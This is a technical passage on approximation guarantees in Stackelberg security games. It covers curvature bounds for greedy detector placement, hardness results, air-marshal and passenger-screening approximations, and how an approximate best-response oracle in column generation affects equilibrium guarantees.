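Here $\Delta_\emptyset(v)$ is the benefit of a detector at $v$ on its own, and $\Delta_{\text{rest}}(v)$ is its benefit when every other location already has one. The minimum runs over locations with $\Delta_\emptyset(v)>0$. The value of $c$ is 0 if no two detectors overlap and 1 if some detector adds nothing once all the others are in place. In the six-target example, C is worth 3.6 alone and 0.36 when added to A and B, a ratio of 0.1. A and B each have a ratio of 1.08/2.7 = 0.4, so $c=1-0.1=0.9$.

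Theorem 1 of Bahamondes and Dahan states that reverse greedy is a $1/(1-c)$-approximation:

$$U(\hat S,\rho)\le\frac{1}{1-c}\,U(S^*,\rho).$$

They credit the bound to Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward (2013), in *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature*. Here is a short argument for it. By supermodularity and the definition of $c$, removing a detector at $v$ from any placement raises the loss by at least $(1-c)\,\Delta_\emptyset(v)$ and at most $\Delta_\emptyset(v)$. Reverse greedy and the optimum both leave out $n-r_D$ locations. We can therefore pair each location that reverse greedy removes with one that the optimum leaves out, matching any location that both leave out with itself.

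When reverse greedy removes $v$, its partner $v^*$ still has a detector, so removing $v$ raises the loss by no more than removing $v^*$ would, which is at most $\Delta_\emptyset(v^*)$. Getting from the full set of detectors to the optimal placement also means removing $v^*$ at some point, and that raises the loss by at least $(1-c)\,\Delta_\emptyset(v^*)$. Each greedy removal therefore costs at most $1/(1-c)$ times as much as its partner's. Adding up all the removals gives

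$$U(\hat S,\rho)-U_{\text{all}}\le\frac{U(S^*,\rho)-U_{\text{all}}}{1-c},$$

where $U_{\text{all}}$ is the loss with detectors everywhere. Since $U_{\text{all}}$ is not negative, the theorem follows.

In the six-target example, the theorem bounds reverse greedy's loss by ten times the optimum, or 6. This bound is uninformative because the loss without any detectors is also 6. The inequality with $U_{\text{all}}=0.24$ gives a slightly tighter bound of 3.84, but reverse greedy found the optimum.

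Curvature partly explains the gap. It compares a detector's benefit on an empty network with its benefit when every other location has a detector, but a defender with 25 detectors and 828 locations never comes close to filling the network. As Sviridenko and colleagues explain, Vondrák proposed a different measure based only on benefits added to the optimal solution, but computing it generally requires knowing that solution.

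The defender can compute $c$ for any attack plan by evaluating each location twice. Bahamondes and Dahan also give a bound that holds for all plans. If at most $d$ locations can monitor each target, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest detection probability, then $c\le1-(1-p_{\max})^d$. This bound is useful because the attacker's plan changes whenever a new column enters, and the factor $\alpha$ carries over to the equilibrium when the algorithm stops.

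In the example, $d=2$ and $p_{\max}=0.9$, so the bound gives $c\le0.99$ and a factor of 100. The proof supports something better. It multiplies the miss probabilities of the *other* detectors that monitor a target, and there are at most $d-1$ of those. Hence

$$c\le1-(1-p_{\max})^{d-1},\qquad \alpha\le\frac{1}{(1-p_{\max})^{d-1}},$$

which gives a factor of 10, the same as the exact curvature. The case without overlap confirms the smaller exponent. There $d=1$, the loss is a simple sum over detectors, and greedy is optimal. The exponent $d-1$ correctly gives a factor of 1, while $d$ would give 10 for detectors with $p=0.9$.

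The guarantee worsens as detectors improve and as more monitors cover the same target. With $p_{\max}=0.5$ and at most three monitors per target, the factor is 4. With $p_{\max}=0.9$ and at most five, it is 10,000. With perfect detectors and any overlap, the formula gives no guarantee.

### Why a good factor for detected attacks is not enough

Forward greedy has a much more famous guarantee, but it applies to detected attacks. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that forward greedy achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum of a nondecreasing submodular function when the number of items is limited. Let $D^*$ be the number of attacks the best placement detects, and suppose greedy's current placement detects $D$. Adding all $r_D$ detectors of the best placement to the current one would bring the total to at least $D^*$. Because benefits shrink as detectors accumulate, at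 least one of these detectors must add $(D^*-D)/r_D$ or more on its own. Greedy's next choice is at least as good, so every step closes at least a fraction $1/r_D$ of the remaining gap. After $r_D$ steps, the gap is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac1{r_D}\Big)^{r_D}D^*\;\le\;\frac{D^*}{e}.$$

The same guarantee holds in the smuggling game, where forward greedy intercepts at least 63% of what the best deployment of checkpoints could.

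But the defender in the inspection game minimizes the attacks that get through, and a 37% shortfall in detections can be many times the optimal loss. Suppose the attacker makes 100 attacks:

| Best placement misses | Greedy is sure to miss at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 37.4 | 37 |
| 0 | 36.8 | unlimited |

The guarantee is informative when the defender can't detect much anyway, and weak when a good placement would detect nearly everything.

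Forward greedy's actual loss, and not just the proven bound, can be many times the optimum. In the six-target example, it is 2.2 times the optimum when $p=0.9$. The ratio rises to about 17 when $p=0.99$, because forward greedy still leaves target 6 unwatched while the optimal loss falls to 0.06. With perfect detectors, the optimal loss is zero and forward greedy still misses one attack, so no finite factor bounds its loss. Il'ev (2001) had already shown that forward greedy has no constant-factor guarantee for minimizing supermodular functions in general.

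Curvature improves the guarantee for detected attacks. Conforti and Cornuéjols showed in 1984 that forward greedy detects at least a fraction

$$a=\frac{1-e^{-c}}{c}$$

of what the best placement detects. This fraction is $1-1/e$ when $c=1$ and approaches 1 as $c$ approaches 0. Bahamondes and Dahan translate the result into undetected attacks by substituting $\sum_e\rho_e-U$ for the number detected. Since the attacker makes at most $r_A$ attacks on average, this gives

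$$U(\hat S,\rho)\le a\,U(S^*,\rho)+(1-a)\,r_A.$$

The second term does not shrink when the optimal loss does, so the bound is not an $\alpha$-approximation in the sense defined above. Bahamondes and Dahan call it weaker than the bound for reverse greedy, and it certainly is when the best loss is close to zero. But in the six-target example $a\approx0.66$, so forward greedy's loss is at most $0.66\times0.6+0.34\times6\approx2.4$, well below the 6 that the factor of 10 allows for reverse greedy. With $c=0.9$ and six attacks, forward greedy has the better bound whenever the best loss is above about 0.22. Forward greedy's actual loss in the example, 1.32, is still worse than reverse greedy's, so the defender cannot determine from the guarantees alone which algorithm will do better on a given network.

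### Better factors, and where they stop

Before the $1/(1-c)$ bound, Il'ev had proved a factor of $(e^t-1)/t$ for reverse greedy, with $t=c/(1-c)$. Il'ev's bound is tighter when $c$ is below about 0.64. At $c=0.5$ it is 1.72, compared with 2 for $1/(1-c)$, but at $c=0.9$ it is about 900, compared with 10.

Sviridenko and colleagues found an algorithm that beats both, with a factor of

$$1+\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac1e$$

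plus an error that can be made as small as desired when $c$ is bounded away from 1. This is 1.37 for $c=0.5$ and 4.3 for $c=0.9$. The algorithm chooses the set $R$ of locations that get no detector. The extra loss from leaving them out, compared with detectors everywhere, is

$$\sum_{v\in R}\Delta_\emptyset(v)\;-\;g(R),$$

where the sum adds up the benefits the detectors would have had on an empty network, and $g(R)$ corrects for the fact that they overlapped with others. In the six-target example, leaving out C costs 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36. The correction $g$ is submodular, and the sum is simple enough to handle exactly. The algorithm therefore loses a share $1/e$ of $g$ at most and nothing on the sum. Curvature limits the sum to $1/(1-c)$ times the optimal extra loss, and combining these facts gives the factor.

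The algorithm of Sviridenko and colleagues would be difficult to use in column generation. One version improves a set by swapping single locations, but it scores each set by an average over many of its subsets, which it must estimate by random sampling. The analysis requires at least on the order of $n^4$ samples per score, and on the French grid $n^4$ is about 470 billion. Sviridenko and colleagues say they preferred a simple analysis to a tight running time, so the true requirement may be far lower, but greedy needs no sampling.

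They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better factor for every supermodular function of curvature $c$ if it evaluates the function on only polynomially many sets. This limit applies to algorithms that treat the loss as a black box, so a better factor may still be possible for the pricing problem, where an algorithm might exploit the explicit formula for the inspection game's loss.

The vertex cover construction that proved the pricing problem NP-hard does give a limit on approximating the inspection game itself. The targets are still a graph's edges and the detector locations its vertices, but all detectors are now perfect. The best placement of $k$ detectors then has a loss of 0 if some $k$ vertices touch every edge, and a positive loss otherwise. When the best loss is 0, an $\alpha$-approximation must also return a loss of 0, since $\alpha \cdot 0 = 0$. A polynomial-time algorithm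 with any approximation factor, even one that grows with the network, would therefore solve vertex cover, so none exists unless P = NP.

In this construction, any one detector adds nothing to the rest, because each edge it covers has a perfect detector at its other end, so $c=1$. Bahamondes and Dahan conclude that there is no polynomial-time approximation for the class of games with $c=1$, though individual games in the class can be easy. For example, reverse greedy solves the six-target example with perfect detectors.

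The problem remains hard when detectors are slightly imperfect. Let every detector miss with probability $q$. If $k$ vertices touch every edge, the best loss is at most $q$, and if not, it is at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of edges. An algorithm with a factor below $1/(mq)$ could therefore distinguish the two cases and solve vertex cover. The curvature is now $1-q$, so reverse greedy guarantees a factor of $1/(1-c)=1/q$, which is only $m$ times larger than this threshold. For example, with $q=1/m^{10}$, reverse greedy guarantees a factor of $m^{10}$, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee less than $m^9$ unless P = NP. A better algorithm could therefore improve on reverse greedy, but some strong dependence on the curvature is unavoidable.

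For detected attacks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than forward greedy's 63% unless P = NP. Feige proved this for the problem of covering as many elements as possible with a fixed number of sets, which is the inspection game's pricing problem when detectors are perfect.

*Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) studies a related problem, maximizing a submodular benefit while keeping a supermodular cost below a limit. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this problem in general, but a greedy rule has constant-factor guarantees if the cost has bounded curvature and the solution may exceed the limit by a bounded factor.

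### Air marshals and passenger screening

In the inspection game, the defender can put a detector at any location regardless of where the others are. Some security games forbid certain combinations, which makes even the defender's successes hard to approximate. *Scaling-up Stackelberg Security Games Applications using Approximations* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) studies two of them. The air marshals' game allows at most one marshal per flight. In airport passenger screening, teams of equipment, such as an X-ray machine with a metal detector, screen passengers grouped by flight and risk level. Each machine can handle a limited number of people, and every passenger must go through some team.

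Both games are zero-sum here, and the payoffs are the defender's gains. An $r$-approximation guarantees the defender at least $1/r$ of the optimal payoff. Sinha and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates either game within a factor of order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon>0$. Here $n$ is the number of vertices in the graph used to build the hard games, and it grows in step with the number of tours or screening teams. A factor of $n$ is close to no guarantee, so this hardness result is about as strong as possible.

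The proofs start from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. In the screening game, each vertex becomes a team, and each edge becomes a machine that both of its teams need. Each machine can handle only one passenger, so two teams joined by an edge cannot both be used. There is only one group of passengers, so the attacker has nothing to choose, and an extra team that never catches the attacker takes everyone the real teams cannot screen. The chance of catching the attacker is proportional to the number of real teams in use, and those teams form an independent set.

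The air marshal proof turns each vertex of a graph into a tour with two valuable flights of its own, and each edge into a flight shared by the tours of its two endpoints, so marshals can't fly both of those tours. There are also $2n$ short tours, each with one of the valuable flights. A team of $2n-k$ marshals can protect all $2n$ valuable flights only if $k$ of them fly vertex tours, which is possible only if the graph has an independent set of size $k$.

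This second result depends on the choice of payoffs. A valuable flight is worth $k$ with a marshal on board and $k-2n$ without one. Spreading the $2n-k$ marshals evenly over the short tours protects each valuable flight with probability $1-k/2n$, which yields a payoff of exactly 0, while the best plan protects them all and yields $k$. The even spread is therefore infinitely worse by payoff ratio, even though it protects each valuable flight at least half the time, since $k$ is at most $n$, and so is within a factor of two of the best plan's protection. The theorem is correct, but a multiplicative guarantee depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale, as with detected and undetected attacks. In the screening proof, the payoff is proportional to the probability of detection, so that probability is itself hard to approximate.

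Sinha and colleagues also show that approximating the equilibrium is at least as hard as approximating the best response. They turn any best-response problem of this type into a game with a single target. An $r$-approximate equilibrium strategy for that game is an average of pure strategies, so at least one of them must be an $r$-approximate best response. For their most general model, which allows arbitrary limits on combinations of assignments, even finding one permitted assignment can be NP-hard, and no approximation factor is possible.

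They then avoid column generation altogether. Their method has three steps.

1. Solve a small linear program for the probability of each single assignment, such as marshal 3 on tour 17, while ignoring whether any mixture of valid assignments produces those probabilities. This gives an optimistic bound on the defender's payoff.
2. Draw a random assignment with those probabilities. For each marshal, this uses the same line construction that turned the attacker's marginal probabilities into a plan.
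3. Repair the draw if it breaks a rule, changing the payoff as little as possible.

Each marshal's tour is drawn independently of the others, so two marshals can end up on the same flight, and the repair step must then take one of them off their tour. The repair rule starts with the tours that contain the most double-booked flights and, where possible, avoids removing marshals from flights that have only one. For passenger screening, the rule moves passengers from overloaded machines to machines with spare capacity, starting with the largest passenger groups, where moving a few people makes the least difference.

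The method's worst-case guarantees are of little practical help. With $k$ marshals, each flight keeps at least a fraction $1/(2^C k)$ of the protection it had in the optimistic program, where $C$ is the largest number of other flights that share a tour with any one flight. For the screening game, the guaranteed factor is $c$ (a constant here, not the curvature) under the condition that the repairs never reduce the chance of detection in any group by more than a factor of $c$, and this condition comes close to assuming the result.

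In tests the random method did far better than its guarantee. Sinha and colleagues used ten marshals and 1,000 tours of five flights each. With 900 flights, a typical flight shares its tours with about twenty others, so the guaranteed fraction is below one in ten million. The random method's payoff was 19% worse than column generation's at 300 flights and 5% worse at 900. It took a few seconds, while column generation reached its one-hour limit at 700 flights. The comparison at 900 flights may therefore be with an unfinished run, which would make the random method look better than it is.

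The percentages also need careful interpretation. The defender's payoff in these tests lies between −1 and −10, and it stays closer to −10 under any plan because ten marshals can protect at most 50 of the 900 flights. A 5% loss in payoff is therefore considerably more than 5% of what the marshals contribute. The method is clearly fast, since it handled 3,500 flights, about the number of international flights that leave the United States each day, in under five seconds.

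The random method did better on passenger screening. At 110 flights, it took about ten seconds, while the best exact method reached the one-hour limit. Its average loss was never above 1.5%. These results depend on the repair rule. When Sinha and colleagues reversed one part of the rule, so that the smallest passenger groups gave way first, the result at 110 flights was 35% worse.

The approach does not carry over to the inspection game. It requires a target's protection to be a weighted sum of the assignment probabilities, which is not true when monitoring sets overlap.

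## What an approximate best response does to the equilibrium guarantee

Given an attack plan, an α-approximate oracle returns a placement that lets through at most α times as many attacks as the best placement against that plan. The defender needs a bound on the final mixture of placements that holds against every plan. Column generation provides one with the same factor, so the mixture's worst-case loss is at most α times the value of the game.

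Suppose column generation runs as before, but with an α-approximate oracle. It stops as soon as the oracle's placement $\hat S$ has a reduced cost of at least $-\varepsilon$, where the tolerance $\varepsilon\ge0$ is a number the defender picks in advance. Let $\hat\sigma^D$ be the defender's mixture at that moment, $\hat\rho$ the attacker's plan and $\hat\nu$ the restricted value. Theorem 2 of Bahamondes and Dahan states that

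$$U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)\;\le\;U(\hat\sigma^D,\hat\rho)\;\le\;\alpha\,U(\sigma^D,\hat\rho)+\varepsilon$$

for every attack plan $\rho$ and every defender mixture $\sigma^D$. The left inequality means that $\hat\rho$ is an exact best response to $\hat\sigma^D$. The right one limits what the defender can gain by switching. Two bounds against the value $V$ of the full game follow:

$$V\;\le\;\max_\rho U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)\;\le\;\alpha V+\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{V-\varepsilon}{\alpha}\;\le\;\min_S U(S,\hat\rho)\;\le\;V.$$

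For example, with $V=0.2$, $\alpha=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the defender's mixture loses at most 0.31, and the attacker's plan gets at least about 0.127 against any placement.

### The proof in four steps

Let $S^*$ be an exact best response to $\hat\rho$. Nobody computes it, but the proof needs it.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\max_\rho U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)=\hat\nu$ | Linear programming duality |
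| 2 | $\hat\nu\le U(\hat S,\hat\rho)+\varepsilon$ | The stopping rule |
| 3 | $U(\hat S,\hat\rho)\le\alpha\,U(S^*,\hat\rho)$ | The oracle's promise |
| 4 | $U(S^*,\hat\rho)\le V$ | The definition of the value |

Substituting each line into the one above gives $\max_\rho U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)\le\alpha V+\varepsilon$.

Step 1 concerns the restricted game, in which the defender may use only the placements on the list $\mathcal I$ and the attacker may use any plan. The solver returns an optimal strategy for each player in that game, so

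$$\hat\nu=\min_{S\in\mathcal I}U(S,\hat\rho)\;\le\;U(\hat\sigma^D,\hat\rho)\;\le\;\max_\rho U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)=r_A\hat\gamma+\sum_e\hat\lambda_e.$$

The left end is the optimal value of the dual program and the right end that of the primal. Strong duality makes the two ends equal, so everything between them is equal too. The attacker therefore has no better reply to $\hat\sigma^D$ than $\hat\rho$. (Bahamondes and Dahan's printed proof leaves out the factor $r_A$ in the last expression, but the theorem itself includes it.)

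The run stops when the reduced cost of $\hat S$, which is $U(\hat S,\hat\rho)-\hat\nu$, is at least $-\varepsilon$. Step 2 rearranges this stopping rule.

α enters only in step 3. By then the tolerance is outside the term that α multiplies, so a bad oracle does not magnify it.

Step 4 uses an equilibrium mixture $\sigma^{D*}$ of the full game, which loses at most $V$ against every plan, including $\hat\rho$. The best single placement $S^*$ against $\hat\rho$ does at least as well as any mixture, so $U(S^*,\hat\rho)\le U(\sigma^{D*},\hat\rho)\le V$.

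The attacker's bound comes from the first three steps, which give $\hat\nu\le\alpha\,U(S^*,\hat\rho)+\varepsilon$. The restricted value $\hat\nu$ is at least $V$, because a shorter list cannot help the defender, so $U(S^*,\hat\rho)\ge(V-\varepsilon)/\alpha$.

### What each player can rely on

The solver reports the exact worst-case loss of the defender's final mixture, $\hat\nu$. The approximate oracle only leaves the defender unsure how much lower the loss could have been, and the theorem bounds that difference.

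The proof uses the oracle's approximation guarantee only once, in the last round, so earlier columns can come from any source, including a dispatcher's guess. If the oracle is reverse greedy, the factor is $1/(1-c)$, where the curvature $c$ is measured only at $\hat\rho$, regardless of the plans from earlier rounds.

An oracle that relies on random sampling, such as the algorithm of Sviridenko and colleagues, may occasionally miss its approximation guarantee, and any miss can end the run too early. If each call fails with probability 0.001 and the run takes 200 rounds, the chance of at least one failure can be almost 20%. Repeating the call before accepting a stop reduces this risk with little extra computation, because the run then ends too early only if every repetition fails.

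The attacker's plan $\hat\rho$ is a best response to the defender's mixture, but it may still be a poor plan, since it only guarantees $(V-\varepsilon)/\alpha$ if the defender switches. Suppose the current loss is $\hat\nu=0.5$, with $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Switching can reduce the loss to 0.2 at best, which is 40% of its current value. Bahamondes and Dahan describe the remaining share as $1/\alpha-\varepsilon/\hat\nu$, which is 30% here, and Bahamondes Pizarro repeats the formula. Bahamondes and Dahan's theorem yields the slightly better $1/\alpha-\varepsilon/(\alpha\hat\nu)$, which is 40%.

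The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is an absolute number of attacks, so how much it matters depends on $V$. In the triangle game, where a perfect detector at one corner misses only the opposite side, $V=1/3$ and the exact oracle's reduced costs are −1, −1/2 and 0 in successive rounds. With any tolerance below 1/2, the run reaches the equilibrium. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, it stops at the list {A, B} with a loss of 1/2, while the theorem's bound is 5/6. With $\varepsilon=1$, it stops at {A} with a loss of 1, and the theorem's bound of 4/3 is uninformative because a single attack can cause a loss of at most 1.

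The bound is loose here because it assumes the defender moves all the probability to the new placement while the attacker's strategy stays fixed, whereas corner C receives only a third of the probability at the equilibrium.

### A game that attains the bound

The six-target example, with two detectors that each catch an attack with probability 0.9, shows that the factor α is the best possible in general. The attacker has six attacks and hits every target whatever the defender does, so the value is the loss under the best placement, {A, B}, which is $V=0.6$.

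Suppose the list starts with {A, C} and the oracle is forward greedy, which returns C with either A or B. Both possible answers lose 1.32, the same as the starting placement, so the reduced cost is zero and the run stops. The oracle is off by a factor of $1.32/0.6=2.2$ against this plan, and the final mixture's loss is exactly 2.2 times the value. All four steps of the proof hold with equality.

Forward greedy's ratio grows as detectors improve, reaching about 17 at a detection probability of 0.99. The final mixture then also loses about 17 times the value of the game.

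The oracle's error carries over in full to the equilibrium guarantee because the attacker's plan never changes. The game amounts to a single pricing problem, so no other placement can make up for an error the oracle makes in the last round.

If the list starts with {A, B} instead, the restricted value is 0.6 from the beginning. Forward greedy again returns a placement that loses 1.32, with a reduced cost of +0.72. The run stops, this time at an exact equilibrium, because the starting column was better, even though the oracle was just as bad as before.

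Adding a column never raises the restricted value, so the final loss cannot exceed that of the best mixture of the starting placements. It therefore helps to put every decent placement on the list at the start, such as those each greedy algorithm finds against a uniform attack plan, or the schedule the company already uses. Running both greedy algorithms in each round and keeping the better result would also have found {A, B} here, since reverse greedy finds it.

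In other games the theorem is far too pessimistic. One example is the earlier triangle with detectors that catch an attack with probability 0.9, which raises the value from 1/3 to 0.4. With the list {A}, the attacker always hits bc, and the loss is 1 for corner A and 0.1 for B or C. With the list {A, B}, the restricted value is 0.55 and the attacker splits evenly between bc and ca. The loss is then 0.1 for C and 0.55 for A or B.

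An oracle with a factor below 5.5 must return C in the second round, and the run then reaches the exact equilibrium. An oracle with a factor between 5.5 and 10 may return A instead, which stops the run at a loss of 0.55. This is 1.375 times the value, while the theorem allows at least 5.5 times. The loss is smaller in this game because mixing two mediocre placements offsets much of the oracle's error. The run can stop in the first round only once the factor reaches 10, and its loss is then 1, or 2.5 times the value.

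### Oracles that make other promises

Step 3 is the only one that mentions the oracle, so a different promise changes only that step. Suppose the oracle guarantees

$$U(\hat S,\rho)\;\le\;a\,U(S^*,\rho)+b$$

for some $a\ge0$ and $b\ge0$. The other three steps stay as they are, and the worst-case loss of the final mixture is at most $aV+b+\varepsilon$. The attacker's plan then guarantees at least $(V-b-\varepsilon)/a$ if $a>0$, which may be negative and so say nothing.

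With $a=1$ and $b=\delta$, the oracle has an additive error, and the bound is $V+\delta+\varepsilon$. An exact program with a time limit is such an oracle, because the gap that branch and bound reports when it stops early can serve as $\delta$.

Forward greedy needs the mixed form. Theorem 2 as Bahamondes and Dahan state it does not cover forward greedy, which has no finite factor in general, although they use it as an oracle alongside reverse greedy. Its guarantee for a single plan has $a=(1-e^{-c})/c$ and $b=(1-a)\,r_A$, so for the equilibrium it gives

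$$\max_\rho U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)\;\le\;a\,V+(1-a)\,r_A+\varepsilon.$$

This bound is the tolerance plus a weighted average of the value and $r_A$, the loss with no detectors. In the worst case, $c=1$ and $a\approx0.63$. With 20 attacks, the bound is then about 16.8 if the value is 15, or 12% above the value, and about 8.6 if the value is 2, or more than four times the value. A defender could accept this guarantee without further work in the first case but not in the second.

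For a single attack, a value of 0.2 and no tolerance, the three kinds of promise compare as follows:

| Oracle's promise | Bound on the worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| At most 1.5 times the best loss | 0.30 |
| At most 0.05 above the best loss | 0.25 |
| Forward greedy with curvature 1 | 0.49 |

### Detected and undetected attacks

Forward greedy's guarantee is one of a family. Say an oracle always detects at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the attacks that the best placement would detect. If the attacker makes $r_A$ attacks, then

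$$r_A-U(\hat S,\rho)\;\ge\;\kappa\,\big(r_A-U(S^*,\rho)\big),$$

which is the mixed promise with $a=\kappa$ and $b=(1-\kappa)\,r_A$. In terms of detections, the final mixture catches at least $\kappa(r_A-V)-\varepsilon$ attacks in the worst case. The fraction carries over to the equilibrium, just as α does.

But the two kinds of guarantee can behave quite differently in the same run. On the triangle with perfect detectors, suppose the oracle is guaranteed to achieve only half of the best detection probability. It can still add B to the list {A} in the first round, as an exact oracle does, after which the attacker splits evenly between bc and ca. Corner C would detect every attack, but A detects half of them, which meets the guarantee, so the oracle may return A.

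A's loss is 1/2, equal to the restricted value, so the reduced cost is zero and the run stops. The defender plays A and B with probability 1/2 each and detects an attack on bc or ca with probability 1/2. At equilibrium the detection probability is 2/3. The guarantee is half of that, or 1/3, so the result satisfies it.

Measured by undetected attacks, though, the oracle's answer satisfies no finite α, because it let through half the attacks when C would have let through none. Theorem 2 therefore does not apply. The final loss of 1/2 is only 1.5 times the value, but that ratio is specific to this game. The attacker's plan fares worse. Although it is a best response to the defender's mixture, it guarantees nothing, because a defender who switched to C would catch every attack.

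An oracle with an approximation guarantee even slightly better than one half would have had to return C, and the run would have ended at the exact equilibrium. An oracle with any finite approximation factor for undetected attacks, even 1,000, would also have had to return C, because C's loss is zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

A guarantee on detections can be better than a factor on undetected attacks when many attacks get through even at the equilibrium. If at least half do, a factor of 2 guarantees nothing, while a guarantee on detections still limits the share that gets through. The table compares an oracle that at most doubles the undetected attacks with one that achieves 63% of the possible detections. Each entry is an upper bound on the share of attacks that get through, with the tolerance set to zero.

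| Share undetected at equilibrium | Factor 2 on undetected attacks | 63% of detections |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 100% | 68% |
| 75% | 100% | 84% |

The two bounds cross when about 27% of attacks get through at the equilibrium. An additive error avoids the issue because $\delta$ more undetected attacks means $\delta$ fewer detections.

### When the attacker's oracle is approximate too

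Step 1 relies on including all of the attacker's options. The inspection game does this because its restricted master problem has a constraint for every target. In double oracle algorithms, such as those for the Mumbai checkpoints, both players choose from partial lists, and a quick search may miss a better route for the attacker.

Suppose the attacker's oracle always finds a reply $\hat T$ that achieves at least a fraction $\beta\le1$ of the best possible loss, and the run stops only when $\hat T$ improves on the restricted value by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_A$. Write $\hat\sigma^A$ for the attacker's mixed strategy in the restricted game. The defender's side works as before:

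$$\hat\nu\;\le\;U(\hat S,\hat\sigma^A)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\alpha V+\varepsilon.$$

The attacker's side now needs its own two steps, one from the oracle's promise and one from the stopping rule:

$$\beta\,\max_T U(\hat\sigma^D,T)\;\le\;U(\hat\sigma^D,\hat T)\;\le\;\hat\nu+\varepsilon_A.$$

Together they give

$$\max_T U(\hat\sigma^D,T)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha V+\varepsilon+\varepsilon_A}{\beta}.$$

With $V=0.2$, $\alpha=1.5$, $\beta=0.8$ and a tolerance of 0.01 on each side, the defender's worst-case loss is at most 0.4. If the attacker's oracle were exact and had no tolerance, the bound would be 0.31. The attacker's weak oracle adds its own error and magnifies the error from the defender's oracle. By the same inequalities, $\hat\sigma^A$ guarantees the attacker at least $(\beta V-\varepsilon-\varepsilon_A)/\alpha$.

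The solver's $\hat\nu$ is the defender's true worst-case loss when the set of attacks is complete, but with lists on both sides it may lie below that loss, and even below $V$. The defender then has to divide $\hat\nu+\varepsilon_A$ by $\beta$ to get an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the attacker's search has no proven $\beta$, the bound has to come from an exact search or some other method. In SNARES, the faster of the Mumbai algorithms, the exact route search at the end of the run restores $\beta=1$.

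Tolerances are convenient in finite games but necessary in some infinite ones. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, studied games where each player chooses from a continuum, such as a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. These games have infinitely many strategies, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to stop by running out of columns to add. They proved that it converges to an equilibrium and reaches an approximate one after finitely many steps.

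### The guarantee for the smuggling game

Before Bahamondes and Dahan, Guo and colleagues had proved a guarantee of this type for their smuggling game, with forward greedy as the defender's oracle. Their Theorem 6 uses the defender's payoff, which is the amount that arrives with a minus sign. A fraction of a negative number is an awkward guarantee, so they measure everything from the payoff with no stations staffed. Let $\hat x$ and $\hat f$ be the defender's mixture and the smuggler's flow at the end of the run, and $F$ the total amount that $\hat f$ sends. As a statement about losses, the theorem reads

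$$U(\hat x,\hat f)\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)V+\frac1e\,F.$$

This is the mixed bound with $a=1-1/e$ and $b=F/e$, and it matches forward greedy's bound for the inspection game at curvature 1. If the smuggler sends 100 units and 60 would arrive in equilibrium, the bound is about 75. If only 5 would arrive, the bound is about 40, which is eight times the equilibrium value.

The theorem bounds the amount that arrives if the smuggler sends $\hat f$. It bounds the worst case only if $\hat f$ is a best response to $\hat x$, which the proof does not require. For example, suppose one road of capacity 10 leaves the origin and then splits into an eastern and a western road, each with a capacity of 10 and a perfect inspection station. The defender can staff one station. At equilibrium, the defender staffs each station half the time, and $V=5$.

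Now suppose the path search misses the western road, though a real search would be unlikely to in a network this small. The defender staffs the eastern station every day, the smuggler's listed flow sends 10 units east, and nothing arrives. Theorem 6 holds easily, because $0\le0.63\times5+0.37\times10\approx6.8$, even though a smuggler who goes west gets all 10 units through.

To bound the worst case, the run must also prove that no unlisted path is worth adding. Recall that $R(p)$ is the share of goods that would survive on path $p$ minus the value $w_e$ of the capacity that one unit uses on each road $e$. If the run has shown that $R(p)\le\eta$ for every path, then any flow $f$ that respects the capacities delivers

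$$\sum_p f_p\sum_S\hat x_S\,\phi(S,p)\;\le\;\sum_p f_p\Big(\sum_{e\in p}w_e+\eta\Big)\;\le\;\sum_e c_e w_e+\eta F_{\max},$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the most that the network can carry. The first sum on the right is the restricted value, so a tolerance of $\eta$ per unit costs the defender at most $\eta F_{\max}$. In the example, the restricted value is zero, the western road has $R(p)=1$, and the bound of 10 is exactly what the smuggler achieves by going west.

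Guo and colleagues have two ways to look for such a path, and both leave a gap. The local search returns a good path if it comes across one, but its failure proves nothing. Their exact program is supposed to settle the matter. They call it convex, but it *maximizes* a convex function, so a solver built for convex problems can stop at a local maximum and report that no path remains. (Their program for the defender minimizes a convex function, so it doesn't have this problem.)

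A chain of linear constraints like the one in the inspection game's pricing program would repair it. For each listed deployment, let $y_i$ be the share of goods that survives the first $i$ of its staffed stations, with $y_0=1$, and let $g_i$ be 1 if the path passes station $i$ and 0 otherwise. The constraints

$$y_i\le y_{i-1},\qquad y_i\le(1-\tau_i)\,y_{i-1}+(1-g_i)$$

leave the share unchanged when the path avoids the station and cut it by the factor $1-\tau_i$ when it does not. The solver is maximizing, so it pushes each $y_i$ with a positive weight up to its limit.

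### Why the column need not be on the list

The two theorems also use different stopping conditions. Guo and colleagues require the oracle to return a deployment that is already on the list, whereas Bahamondes and Dahan only require the returned deployment to have a reduced cost of at least $-\varepsilon$.

With exact oracles, the usual rule is to stop when both players' best responses are already on their lists. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) explains that neither player can then gain by leaving the restricted equilibrium, so it is an equilibrium of the full game. A repeat from an approximate oracle does not guarantee this. In the triangle run with the half-detection oracle, A was already on the list when the oracle returned it, but the defender could still have cut the loss from 1/2 to 0 by moving to C.

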